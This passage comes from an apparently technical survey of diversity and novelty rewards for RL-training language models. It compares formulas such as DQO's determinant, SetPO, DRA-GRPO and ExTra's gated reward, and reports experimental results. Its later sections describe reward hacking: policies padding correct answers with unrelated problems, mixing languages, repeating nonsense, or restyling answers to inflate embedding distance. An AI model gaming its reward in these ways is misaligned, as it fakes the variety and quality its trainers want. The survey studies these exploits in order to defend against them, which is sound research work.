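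In Chen and colleagues' tests, a weight of 0.5 worked better than the default of 1. On Dolly, it raised distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.83 and quality from 6.56 to 6.72. On GSM8K, it raised distinct-4 from 0.42 to 0.49 and quality from 76.3% to 77.5%. At a weight of 0.1, however, quality on Dolly collapsed.

The determinant also gives a geometric picture of the trade-off between quality and variety. Without the identity matrix, and with α equal to the weight on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, the best policy samples a group in proportion to the squared volume spanned by rescaled embeddings. A higher reward makes a response's vector longer, so the volume grows with better answers as well as with wider angles between the vectors, which reflect more varied answers. With α = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies the squared volume by about 2.7, which compensates for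 a determinant 2.7 times smaller. The identity matrix that stabilises training makes this picture only approximate.

### The city experiment

Chen and colleagues compared the determinant with the mean pairwise distance as group scores on their city-recommendation prompt. They trained one model with each score and a third on quality alone, then drew 100 samples from each model.

| Reward | Cities named (times out of 100) |
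|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven other cities once each |

The determinant produced eleven cities and the mean distance produced four, but the count of eleven overstates the difference, because seven of those cities appear only once and the top three account for 86 of the 100 samples. If we treat the embeddings of different cities as orthogonal and apply the Vendi formula to each city's share of the samples, the effective number of cities is 1.1 for the quality reward, 3.0 for the mean distance and 4.6 for the determinant.

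Two cities received 85% of the recommendations under the mean distance, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the clustering problem. This is plausible, but it requires the other cities to lie closer to these two than the two lie to each other, and the paper doesn't report the distances. The experiment also covers only one prompt, with one reported model per method. It shows that the choice of score can matter a lot when answers are short and easy to tell apart, but the results may differ for long solutions to a mathematics problem.

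### SetPO and crowded neighbourhoods

Li and colleagues start from the density around each response. Let m_i be the mean similarity of response i to the others in its group, so a high value means a crowded neighbourhood. The group's score D is the average of a decreasing function of these densities:

D = (1/k) Σ −log(1 + m_i)

Each response's credit is D for the whole group minus D for the group without it. For A, B and C, the densities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and D is −0.40. Removing C leaves A and B, which are near-copies, with D = −0.64, so C's credit is +0.24. Removing A leaves B and C with D = −0.26, so A's credit is −0.14. B's credit is also −0.14.

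Negative credits matter because Li and colleagues add the credit after normalisation. If A, B and C are all correct, training then makes A and B slightly less likely, whereas adding the plain mean distance at the same point would make all three more likely.

Li and colleagues present SetPO as a set-level alternative to pairwise methods, but it behaves much like the mean distance. When every response is equally crowded, D depends only on the mean similarity, so in the example at the start of this section it also ranks the two pairs of copies above the four different answers (−0.550 against −0.560). The logarithm is meant to reward rare responses more than proportionally, but its slope varies only by a factor of two between m = 0 and m = 1, and it is almost a straight line between 0.8 and 0.9, where an assistant's answers tend to lie. Li and colleagues also prove that a response's credit falls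 whenever its similarity to any other member rises, a desirable property that the mean distance shares.

The results are nonetheless among the best for any group score. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K, with six responses per prompt, and tested it on six benchmarks with five random seeds. Adding the diversity credit to GRPO raised average accuracy on one attempt from 47.2% to 52.8%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 43.4% to 46.7%.

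On the Countdown task, where the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, variety was measured by counting the different correct answers. With seven responses per prompt in training, the number of problems with at least two different solutions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of solutions on those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5. This count doesn't use embeddings, so it is stronger evidence of new answers than a larger distance would be. The experiments don't compare the formula with the mean distance or the determinant, so they support rewarding variety within a group more than they support this formula in particular.

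### Dividing the reward by the similarities

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, change the quality reward itself instead of adding a second term. They divide the reward R of each response by one plus its summed similarity to the others:

adjusted reward_i = R_i / (1 + Σ s_ij), summed over the other responses j

The divisor is the sum of row i of the Gram matrix. It is derived from a graph-cut function, which measures how strongly one item is connected to the rest of a set. If A, B and C are all correct with R = 1, the row sums are 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6, and the adjusted rewards are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.63. Four identical correct answers get 0.25 each, so their total reward equals that of one unique answer.

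Because the adjustment is a division, a wrong answer with a reward of zero stays at zero however unusual it is, so the design needs no separate gate. Rewards cannot be negative, though, because common mistakes would then be penalized less than rare ones. If wrong answers scored −1, four copies of a mistake would each receive −0.25, while a unique mistake would keep nearly the full penalty. The sum also includes similarities to wrong responses, so a correct answer that resembles several failed attempts loses reward.

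GRPO normalises the adjusted rewards, so A and B again get advantages of −0.71 although both are correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then about −0.06, −0.06 and +0.11, in proportion to the actual differences between the rewards.

The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained on 7,000 problems with six responses each, and an embedder that accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO. Some of these benchmarks are small, and the largest gain with GRPO, from 30.0% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, is two more problems solved out of 30. The benchmarks measure whether a single attempt is correct, so they don't show whether the trained model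 gives more varied answers.

### The marginal pairwise reward

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* uses a novelty reward to train a model that rewrites expert solutions in more natural language, so that a second model can learn from them with less damage to its other abilities. The rewriting model produces ten versions of each solution, and the diversity reward is computed only among those that pass a check of the final answer and the reasoning. The group's score D is the mean distance between pairs of these versions, where each distance is half the cosine distance. A version's diversity reward is the amount by which D would fall without it, or zero if D would rise.

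Suppose the halved distances are 0.05 between responses A and B, 0.35 between A and C, and 0.35 between B and C. Their average, D, is 0.25. Removing C lowers D to 0.05, so C gets a reward of 0.20, the size of the drop. Removing either A or B raises D to 0.35, so A and B get no reward.

This leave-one-out score contains no more information than the mean distance. With m rewrites in the group, where m is at least three, the marginal contribution simplifies to

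contribution_i = 2(d̄_i − D) / (m − 2)

where d̄_i is the mean distance from rewrite i to the others. The formula ranks rewrites exactly as their mean distances do, so it inherits the clustering problem. The contributions also add up to zero before negative values are cut off, and a group whose members are all equally far apart earns nothing, whether they are 0.01 or 0.5 apart.

In a group of two, each rewrite gets the full distance between them as its reward, because the score of a single rewrite is defined as zero. If exactly two rewrites pass the check and their halved distance is 0.10, each gets 0.10. If a third valid rewrite is at the same distance from both, all three get zero.

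The diversity reward had a small measured effect. On a 3-billion-parameter model, leaving it out when training the rewriter lowered the second model's average score on mathematics from 21.12 to 20.18. Leaving out a different reward, for rewrites that the original model would be likely to generate, lowered the score on general tasks from 43.17 to 39.37.

### A bonus from the policy's hidden states

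Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, don't use a sentence embedder. Their vector for a response is the average, over all its tokens, of the language model's last-layer hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model predicts each next token. They compress this average to 512 numbers with a random projection. Writing h_i for the result, the bonus is

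bonus_i = h_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ h_i, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

and the sum runs over the group. The matrix Σ records how much the group already covers each direction. A response that points in a well-covered direction gets a small bonus, and one in a new direction gets a large one, up to a maximum of 1. Statisticians call this quantity a leverage score. Here λ is a constant that keeps the matrix invertible, and a separate weight sets the size of the bonus in the reward.

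The formula is closely related to DQO's determinant. With the same unit vectors and λ = 1, DQO's credit equals −log(1 − bonus), so both rank the responses in a group identically. The main difference is in the vectors. Hidden states need no second model and have no separate input limit, but they reflect whatever the language model uses to predict text and aren't trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

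The abstract describes the hidden states as those of the pre-trained model, but the training formula refers to the current policy. If the states come from the policy being trained, an update can change a text's vectors even when the text stays the same. The policy could then earn a higher bonus without writing anything different, which can't happen with a frozen embedder.

A small λ makes the bonus less useful in small groups, because a handful of vectors in 512 dimensions nearly always point in somewhat different directions. For example, with λ = 1, two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.95 each get a bonus of 0.35, while a vector at right angles to both gets 0.50. With λ = 0.01, the near-copies get 0.91 and the unrelated vector gets 0.99.

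Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. They sampled a large pool of answers to each problem, repeatedly picked the one with the highest bonus given those already picked, and counted how many answers they had to check before finding a correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this was over 50% more efficient than random picking on four mathematics and coding tasks. Because the answers were fixed, no policy could exploit the bonus, and correctness was measured independently of it. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last or second-to-last token alone.

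They then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems with 80 attempts each as a model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. A rival method that rewards correct but unlikely answers did slightly better than the bonus up to 64 attempts and worse beyond that. The advantage of the bonus therefore appears mainly with many attempts, as one would expect from a reward for covering more approaches.

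### The scores side by side

The table gives each score for A, B and C, and for a response in two groups of four. DRA-GRPO's entries are the adjusted rewards when every response is correct. The hidden-state bonus uses λ = 1 and the same vectors as the other scores.

| Score | A and B | C | Four copies | Four at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| DQO's determinant credit | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
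| SetPO | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| DRA-GRPO | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Marginal pairwise reward | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden-state bonus | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Every score ranks C above A and B. SetPO and the marginal pairwise reward give zero to both a completely collapsed group and a perfectly varied one. This matters less under GRPO, because adding the same credit to all four responses before normalisation has no effect, whatever its size. In all these designs, a policy that samples four identical responses gets no signal about how to vary them.

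### What changes as the group grows

Every score takes little compute, but the amount grows with group size at different rates. Computing the Gram matrix takes one similarity per pair, which is 6 for four responses, 28 for eight and 2,016 for 64. DRA-GRPO and the marginal pairwise reward then need only row sums, so their compute also grows with the square of the group size. SetPO's does too, because the density around each response after a removal can be calculated directly from its density before.

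The number of steps needed to compute the determinant grows with the cube of the group size, from 64 for four responses to about 262,000 for 64 responses. Chen and colleagues put the time at microseconds for groups of fewer than ten. Chen, Zhu and colleagues decided against a determinant version because it requires a separate determinant for each response left out. A single matrix inversion avoids these separate determinants, since DQO's credit for response i is minus the logarithm of the i-th diagonal entry of (L + I)⁻¹.

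The hidden-state bonus takes about 512² operations, or 262,000, for each response added to the matrix. The matrix stays at about one megabyte however many responses it covers, so a designer could use the bonus to compare responses with a long history without storing every embedding. Tuyls and colleagues, however, compute it only within the group during training.

Running the embedder takes longer than computing the scores. Each DRA-GRPO training step took about 90 seconds, compared with 84 without the adjustment, and memory use rose by 1.4%.

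Most of the added computation comes from sampling more responses. On Dolly, Chen and colleagues varied the group size with α fixed at 1. Distinct-4 was 0.62 with two responses per prompt, slightly below the 0.64 of the model trained on quality alone, and rose to 0.69 with four, 0.76 with six and 0.79 with eight. Raising α to 1.5 also gave 0.79 with only four responses. Single-response quality was 5.47 in that setting and 5.64 with eight responses and α at 1, but their reported scores for the same setting vary by much more than this difference.

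Changing the group size may also require changing the weight on the diversity reward. DQO's credit for a unique response stays near log 2 at any group size. SetPO's credits shrink roughly in inverse proportion to group size, so doubling the group halves the pressure toward variety at the same λ. The marginal pairwise reward shrinks faster than that when groups are small. For the same gap between a rewrite's mean distance and the group's, the reward is eight times as large with three valid rewrites as with ten.

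## When the policy adds irrelevant or garbled text

Every score described so far depends on where a response's embedding lies, and a policy can move the embedding without changing its answer. The best-documented way is to solve the problem correctly and then keep writing about an unrelated topic.

### Correct answers followed by something else

This padding appeared when Chen and colleagues trained DQO on GSM8K with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. In one published sample, the problem asks how many coins a girl has. The response reaches the correct total of 110, marks it as the final answer, and then starts to solve a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a long sum of powers of five.

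Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that only text close to the prompt would earn a novelty reward. The policy then padded its answers with text that superficially resembled the prompt. In the second published sample, the problem is about Bobby's lunch breaks. After the correct answer of 5 hours, the policy adds a new problem about walking Bobby's dog and solves it, giving 14 in the same final-answer format.

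The checker in training presumably used the first marked answer, because one that used the last would have found 14 and rejected the response. A simple partial fix would be to reject any response that continues after its first final answer, or to embed only the text before that answer. Chen and colleagues don't report trying either rule, and a policy could respond by putting the irrelevant text before the answer.

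### Why padding pays

A toy model shows how much padding can increase embedding distance. Let the orthogonal unit vectors a and p be the embeddings of the answer alone and the padding alone. If a response is half answer and half padding, and the embedder averages over the text and normalizes the result, the response's embedding is (a + p) / √2.

Now take two responses with the same answer and unrelated padding, p₁ and p₂. Their similarity is

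(a + p₁) · (a + p₂) / 2 = 1/2

because every product except a · a is zero. Without padding, the two responses are identical and their distance is 0. With padding, it is 0.5, although neither contains a new answer. An assistant's answers to one prompt are often only about 0.1 apart, so padding could pay several times as much as ordinary variation between answers.

The prompt-similarity multiplier reduces the reward for padding but doesn't remove it. If the prompt's embedding points along a, the padded response has a similarity of 0.71 to the prompt, and its reward is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.35. Repeating the answer without padding gives a similarity of 1 and a reward of 1 × 0 = 0.

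If a fraction f of the text is padding, the response's embedding points along (1 − f)a + fp, so the rewards also depend on f.

| Share of padding | Distance between two responses | Similarity to the prompt | Distance × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 59% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With the plain distance, adding more padding always increases the reward. With the multiplier, the reward is highest when about 59% of the response is padding. The multiplier therefore discourages very long padding, but a response with no padding still gets no reward.

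The toy model also suggests why the policy switched to padding about Bobby. Suppose padding fills 75% of a response. If the padding is unrelated to the prompt, the reward is 0.28. If its embedding has a similarity of 0.3 to the prompt's, the padded responses are closer together (0.69 apart instead of 0.90), but their similarity to the prompt rises from 0.32 to 0.55, and the reward rises to 0.38. Adding a new problem about the same character is an easy way to get that similarity.

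Real paddings share a language and often a format, so their embeddings are not orthogonal and the gains are smaller than in the orthogonal case. Padding can still raise the reward as long as different paddings have different embeddings. A school mathematics problem has a few sensible solutions, while the supply of unrelated text is unlimited. A reward based on a memory of past responses eventually stops rewarding repeated solutions, but it would keep rewarding new padding.

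### When the diversity term is too strong

Padding benefits the policy only if the gain in credit exceeds any loss of quality. In a group of four identical correct answers, each gets a DQO credit of 0.22. If one response adds padding equal in length to its answer, its credit rises to 0.49, a gain of 0.26 when calculated from the unrounded values. Chen and colleagues divide the quality rewards by an empirical maximum to bring them to a similar scale, so with a diversity weight α of 1, padding raises the total reward unless it lowers the response's quality reward by more than about a quarter of that maximum.

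This gain depends heavily on the weight of the identity matrix, which keeps DQO's determinant away from zero. At a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the same padding raises the response's credit from −2.02 to −0.48, a gain of 1.54 that would outweigh even a drop in quality from the maximum to zero.

The experiments show roughly the kind of collapse this arithmetic predicts. Distinct-4 and quality mean the same as in the comparison of embedders, but the Dolly scores are comparable only within this table.

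| Task | α | Identity weight | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |
| Dolly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.47 | 8.77 |
| Dolly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 73.3 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
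| GSM8K | 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

On Dolly, with α at 1, cutting the identity weight to 0.1 made almost every four-word sequence unique and nearly halved the quality of a single response. The best of ten responses from that policy scored 6.38, slightly below a single response from the default policy, so the extra variety did not help. Halving α prevented most of the drop in quality.

On GSM8K, the same change with α = 1 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 3 points but raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right. Someone who samples many solutions and can check them might accept the lower single-attempt accuracy. At α = 2, both measures fell.

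Chen and colleagues don't show samples from the collapsed Dolly policy, so we can't tell whether its text was garbled, fluent but irrelevant, or bad in various other ways. A distinct-4 of 0.96 is consistent with all of these.

### A reward model that scores the whole response

Chen and colleagues dealt with the padding on GSM8K by replacing the outcome reward with a reward model of about a billion parameters. They say the exploit does not occur with this model because it scores the entire response, not just the final answer. Unlike the prompt-similarity multiplier, the reward model can penalise a second problem about Bobby's dog as irrelevant.

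Using a reward model to penalize irrelevant or garbled text has two weaknesses. First, the penalty has to outweigh the gain in diversity, and the Dolly runs that collapsed were already using the same reward model. Second, that model also provides the quality score on Dolly, so if the policy found padding that the reward model scored highly, quality would appear intact. GSM8K is better evidence because accuracy there doesn't depend on the reward model, but accuracy can't reveal padding after a correct answer.

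Chen and colleagues also list a practical limitation of DQO, which is that it needs a reward model. Training on reasoning tasks commonly uses outcome rewards instead because they are simple and hard to dispute.

*Creative Priming* (2026) describes a baseline, Diversified GRPO, that multiplies each response's quality by its diversity instead of adding them, and optionally multiplies by its distance from a reference set as well. Text with zero quality then earns no reward, however unusual it is. But multiplication is a weak defence when distances are small. If padding raises a response's distance from 0.1 to 0.5, the product rises unless quality falls by at least 80%.

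### Fluency penalties and format checks

A fluency penalty lowers the reward for text to which a reference language model assigns low probability, usually measured by the average log-probability per token. It penalizes garbled text because random characters and scrambled words are improbable. For example, if an answer has an average negative log-probability of 0.5 per token and the policy adds an equal number of tokens of random characters that average 8, the average for the whole response rises to 4.25.

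Padding with fluent text hardly changes the average. The penalty would probably miss both samples from GSM8K, because the question about powers of five and the story about Bobby's dog are ordinary mathematical prose. The penalty can also discourage the novelty that the reward is meant to encourage, because an unusual but good answer is improbable too.

The standard GRPO objective already contains something similar, a penalty on the policy's divergence from its starting model. The penalty is optional, and Hu and colleagues turn it off in *ExTra*.

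A format check is simpler. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies a hard constraint so that the policy can't gain reward from trivially short or malformed stories. The paper's quality reward takes one of five values between −1 and 1, and the lowest presumably goes to stories that fail the check. A well-formed story with an irrelevant second half might still pass.

The same paper uses the usual measures of lexical and semantic diversity only for evaluation, on the grounds that a policy can exploit them when they are part of the reward. It rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named entities instead. This removes the direct incentive to shift embeddings, though a policy could still try to change the labels for these attributes without writing a different story.

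### A gate on correct answers

Hu and colleagues gate the novelty reward so that only correct responses receive it. The reward is one minus the response's highest similarity to the other correct responses in its group and up to six recent correct ones for the same prompt. The trainer multiplies this reward by a weight γ and adds it after normalisation. Novelty can therefore never lift a wrong answer above a right one in the same group. In a group with only wrong answers, no response gets any reward, so the policy has no incentive to fail in varied ways.

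The gate doesn't stop the padding exploit, because every padded response is correct. When the whole group is correct, the normalised rewards are all zero and novelty is the only signal left, so nothing penalises the padding. Hu and colleagues prove that their reward counts newly discovered kinds of solution, but they assume that two responses using the same kind of solution have a similarity of 1, and padding violates that assumption.

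Adding the bonus after normalisation limits the harm from padding. Suppose five of six correct responses are identical and the sixth gives the same answer plus an equal length of padding. Its similarity to the others is 0.71, so its novelty is 0.29 and theirs is 0. The table shows the resulting advantages with γ = 1.

| Where the trainer adds novelty | Padded response | Each of the five copies |
|---|---|---|
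| Before normalisation | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| After normalisation | +0.29 | 0 |

Adding novelty afterwards makes the push toward padding about an eighth as strong and leaves the plain answers unpunished.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) makes the opposite choice. It mixes an accuracy reward with a diversity reward before normalisation and presents the resulting spread of rewards within a group as an advantage, since it gives the policy something to learn from. The spread does provide this signal when every answer in the group is correct, but the policy will learn from any difference the diversity reward detects, even if that difference is worthless.

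*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to the nearest other image in the group and leaves negative advantages unchanged. A poor image gains nothing from being different. Applied to text, the rule would still favour a padded correct answer over an exact copy of another answer, because it would multiply the copy's advantage by zero. It would also shrink most positive advantages to about a tenth when answers lie 0.1 apart, while leaving the penalties for wrong answers unchanged.

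### What ExTra's results show

*ExTra* combines the gated novelty reward with a second technique for hard problems. When all six responses to a prompt are wrong, the trainer selects a partial solution that the model wrote with low uncertainty and later prompts the policy to continue it. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and averaged its results over six mathematics benchmarks.

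| Method | Correct on one attempt | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Continuing partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty reward only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain came from the novelty reward. On a second model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method gained less: 1.0 point with one attempt and 2.6 points with 16 attempts.

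These figures show that the reward helped the model solve problems. They don't rule out padding, since a correct answer followed by irrelevant text still counts as correct, and Hu and colleagues report no test for it. The input limit of the embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, may have accidentally discouraged some padding. Training responses could run to 4,096 tokens, so text added at the end of a long solution would usually fall past the limit and add nothing to the reward.

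The novelty weight also has a limit that the gate doesn't remove. Hu and colleagues varied γ while keeping the second technique.

| Novelty weight γ | Correct on one attempt | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At γ = 5, both measures were lower than in the run with no novelty reward, even though wrong answers never received a novelty reward. In an evenly split group, a correct response has an advantage of 1 from correctness, and novelty can add up to 5 more. The updates therefore mostly favor the most unusual correct answers, and the policy learns less about how to be correct. A gate preserves the ranking of responses within each group, but it does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved.

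Hu and colleagues also replaced the embedding distance with other measures of novelty. Counting new four-word sequences gave 51.0% on one attempt and 68.2% on 16, so embeddings mattered mainly when the model had many attempts. Embedding novelty took longer to compute, though, adding about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 37 for the word sequences. The batch was 512 prompts with six responses each, far more text per step than in most timings other papers report.

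### Clipping and conditional payment

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly tested what happens without a gate. One version of their method, DIVER, measures how little a response's word sequences overlap with those of its group, and another counts equations that appear in no other response. Neither version uses embeddings, but the results are useful here because a policy can exploit these rewards in ways similar to embedding-distance rewards.

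They compared four rules for paying the diversity reward:

- When only correct responses received it, test accuracy held up and responses stayed at a reasonable length.
- When all responses received it, or only wrong ones, accuracy fell sharply and responses became extremely long, because long text made it easier to collect diversity.
- When all responses received it but a penalty discouraged length, the length stayed under control and accuracy was still poor.

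The length penalty failed because the extra length was only a side effect of rewarding diversity, and the policy still received the same reward for varied wrong answers. In the toy model above, embedding distance also rises with the amount of padding, so a length penalty would probably shorten the padding without removing the incentive to add it.

DIVER's trainer also caps each diversity reward at 0.65. It multiplies the capped reward by a weight λ that starts at 0.1 and falls during training, then adds the result to the correctness reward. Diversity can therefore add at most 0.065, compared with 1 for a correct answer. This has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers, but a large effect when all the answers are correct, because DIVER adds the diversity reward before normalisation and GRPO rescales even small differences.

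The cap helps in that case. Once every response is above it, they all get the same reward, so the policy has no incentive to diversify further. This may have happened often, since responses from the trained model had an average word-sequence diversity of 0.70, already above the cap. A cap on embedding distance would have to be much lower to have the same effect. The padded responses in the toy model are 0.5 apart, so a cap of 0.65 would not reduce their reward. With a cap of 0.15, an ordinary difference between answers would earn the full reward, leaving little extra to gain from padding.

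Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. They define the reward at each token as the change in diversity that the token causes, a form of reward shaping that is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. But their derivation shows that these changes add up to the diversity of the finished response. Two correct responses with the same correctness reward can then have different total rewards, so a policy that always repeats one correct answer stops being optimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, and the runs that rewarded all responses confirm that another safeguard is needed.

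The evidence that the policy didn't pad its answers is stronger for DIVER than for *ExTra*, but it is still indirect. A language model ranked the responses of five models for completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and DIVER's came first or tied for first in 76.4% of cases. Irrelevant text after the answer should have counted against it on relevance and efficiency. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% with both diversity measures, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO baseline.

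Scoring only the beginning of each response might also block padding. Hu, Zhang and colleagues computed diversity on the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens and found that each did worse than scoring the whole response. They were not trying to prevent padding, but their result suggests that this defence would hurt performance.

### Nonsense that differs from run to run

The experiments so far involve tasks with some check on quality. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three instances of a language model talk to one another with no task or set topic, usually for 200 rounds. They divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and embedded each block. They then measured within-run distance, between a block and the opening of the same conversation, and cross-run distance, between blocks from separate conversations at the same stage.

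Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied. Only one, training the open model Qwen-7B with GRPO on a reward for diverse output, raised cross-run distance by a statistically significant amount. In the transcripts, however, each trained run had degenerated into its own repetitive, often nonsensical sequences, and the runs were far apart because these sequences differed. Within-run distance did not reliably increase, and the vocabulary stopped growing early. They therefore don't count the result as a success.

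Cross-run distance is nearly the same as mean distance within a group, since both compare samples that share a starting point. If a policy samples four responses and each repeats a different meaningless phrase, a within-group novelty reward will score the group highly. The experiment had only three runs per condition and one trained model, so it shows that this failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

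The same study also suggests that one kind of nonsense, nearly random words, would earn little novelty reward, because the embedder placed all such text in almost the same spot. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which makes the choice of words close to random, increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, while cross-run distance fell from 0.45 to 0.02. For GPT-4-mini, vocabulary grew about 21-fold and the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.04.

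Averaging may explain this. Each block could contain several thousand tokens, and the average of that many random word vectors is nearly the same every time. When a block repeats one odd phrase, the average keeps the direction of that phrase. If this is right, an embedding-distance reward is low for long random noise and high for repeated nonsense. Short texts may behave differently because they have fewer tokens to average. In Tevet and Berant's test on single responses, the distance rose with temperature up to 1.2.

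Repetition is also the hardest kind of garbled text for a fluency penalty to catch. After a few copies of a phrase, a language model predicts the next copy almost perfectly, so the average surprise per token falls as the text gets longer.

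## When the policy changes style or wording but not content

A policy can also move a response's embedding by writing the same answer as a list instead of prose, in a warmer tone, with a different opening phrase, in a character's voice, or in another language. This is harder to see than padding, where the text continues after the answer, because each response may be complete, relevant and correct even though the whole group contains only one answer.

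### Why training would find it

Changing the form of an answer lowers its quality little, while trying a new idea may lower it a lot. Suppose a policy solves a problem 80% of the time with its usual method and 50% of the time with an unfamiliar one, and a correct answer is worth 1. Writing the usual solution in a new style adds a novelty reward of 0.1 without reducing accuracy, while the unfamiliar method adds 0.3. The expected total reward is then 0.90 for the new style and 0.80 for the new method.

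A gate on correctness widens this gap, because the totals become 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 for restyling and 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 for the unfamiliar method. These numbers are invented, but a gate generally has this effect, since a restyled correct answer always passes it and an unfamiliar method often doesn't.

Changes in style or wording also transfer between prompts. Opening with a question works for almost any prompt, so training can reinforce the habit in many groups at once, whereas a new proof helps with one problem. The policy also probably varies its phrasing by chance far more often than its method, so there are more restyled answers for training to reinforce.

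Comparing responses within a group makes this exploit harder. A style adds no reward once every response shares it, so the policy can exploit the reward only by keeping several styles in use and choosing among them at random.

### What researchers have observed

The clearest case is language mixing, which *Forty Shades of Blue* reports for MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer each prompt under six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 3". A response's novelty is half its cosine distance from the nearest of the other five, computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings. The reward also penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting faults such as printing the role label. Without the language penalty, quality dropped in some cases because the policy learned to mix languages.

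MoDA already had a quality gate at that point, and the paper's abstract credits the gate with preventing language switching. To set the gate, a reward model scores five answers from the untrained model, and the threshold is

τ = lowest score + α · (highest score − mean score)

If the five untrained answers score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3, which four of them reach. A gate like this excludes answers that are clearly worse than before, but it has no effect on an ordinary answer that has only been reworded or restyled.

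The embedder helps to explain why switching language raised the novelty reward. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, embedded summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian, then searched a pool of about 3,800 for each summary's translation. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the correct translation ranked first in 0.3% of searches between German and Italian. Summaries of other rulings, presumably in the same language, were almost always closer. With this embedder, translating a text changes its embedding as much as a large change of subject would.

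Two other papers study related rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. On mathematics, the policy switched languages or ended with reflections on how hard the problem had been. Because this reward is based on wording rather than embeddings, the result shows only that policies find changes of form when these are rewarded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Tibetan text for embedding similarity to a reference. They added a check on the text's script in advance because a multilingual embedder might reward mixed-language text, but they don't report seeing this happen.

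The MoDA paper reports diversity scores from an entailment classifier as well as embedding distances. For Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the average embedding distance over four tasks from 0.312 to 0.390, while the classifier's diversity score was 0.464 before and after. A change in style but not content could explain this result. The classifier may also have missed real differences, since it was trained on labels based on the first 200 tokens of each response.

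With reasoning switched on, MoDA's answers to one set of open-ended prompts were 0.909 apart on average, compared with 0.136 for the untrained model. Answers to the same question normally share at least a topic, so a distance that large is a reason to read the responses. The quality figure reported beside it is accuracy on general benchmarks, where the model answers without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of these varied answers. On NoveltyBench, where the quality score does cover the varied answers, the score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

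Some of MoDA's new variety is real. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the untrained model gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. When asked for a well-received book, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles each named a different book, although four of the titles contain "Night" or "Midnight".

None of these studies reports a policy that varied its tone, persona or opening phrase to raise an embedding distance. That exploit is an inference from the incentives and the language case. It would be harder to notice, because each response would look normal on its own.

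### Content and style in three dimensions

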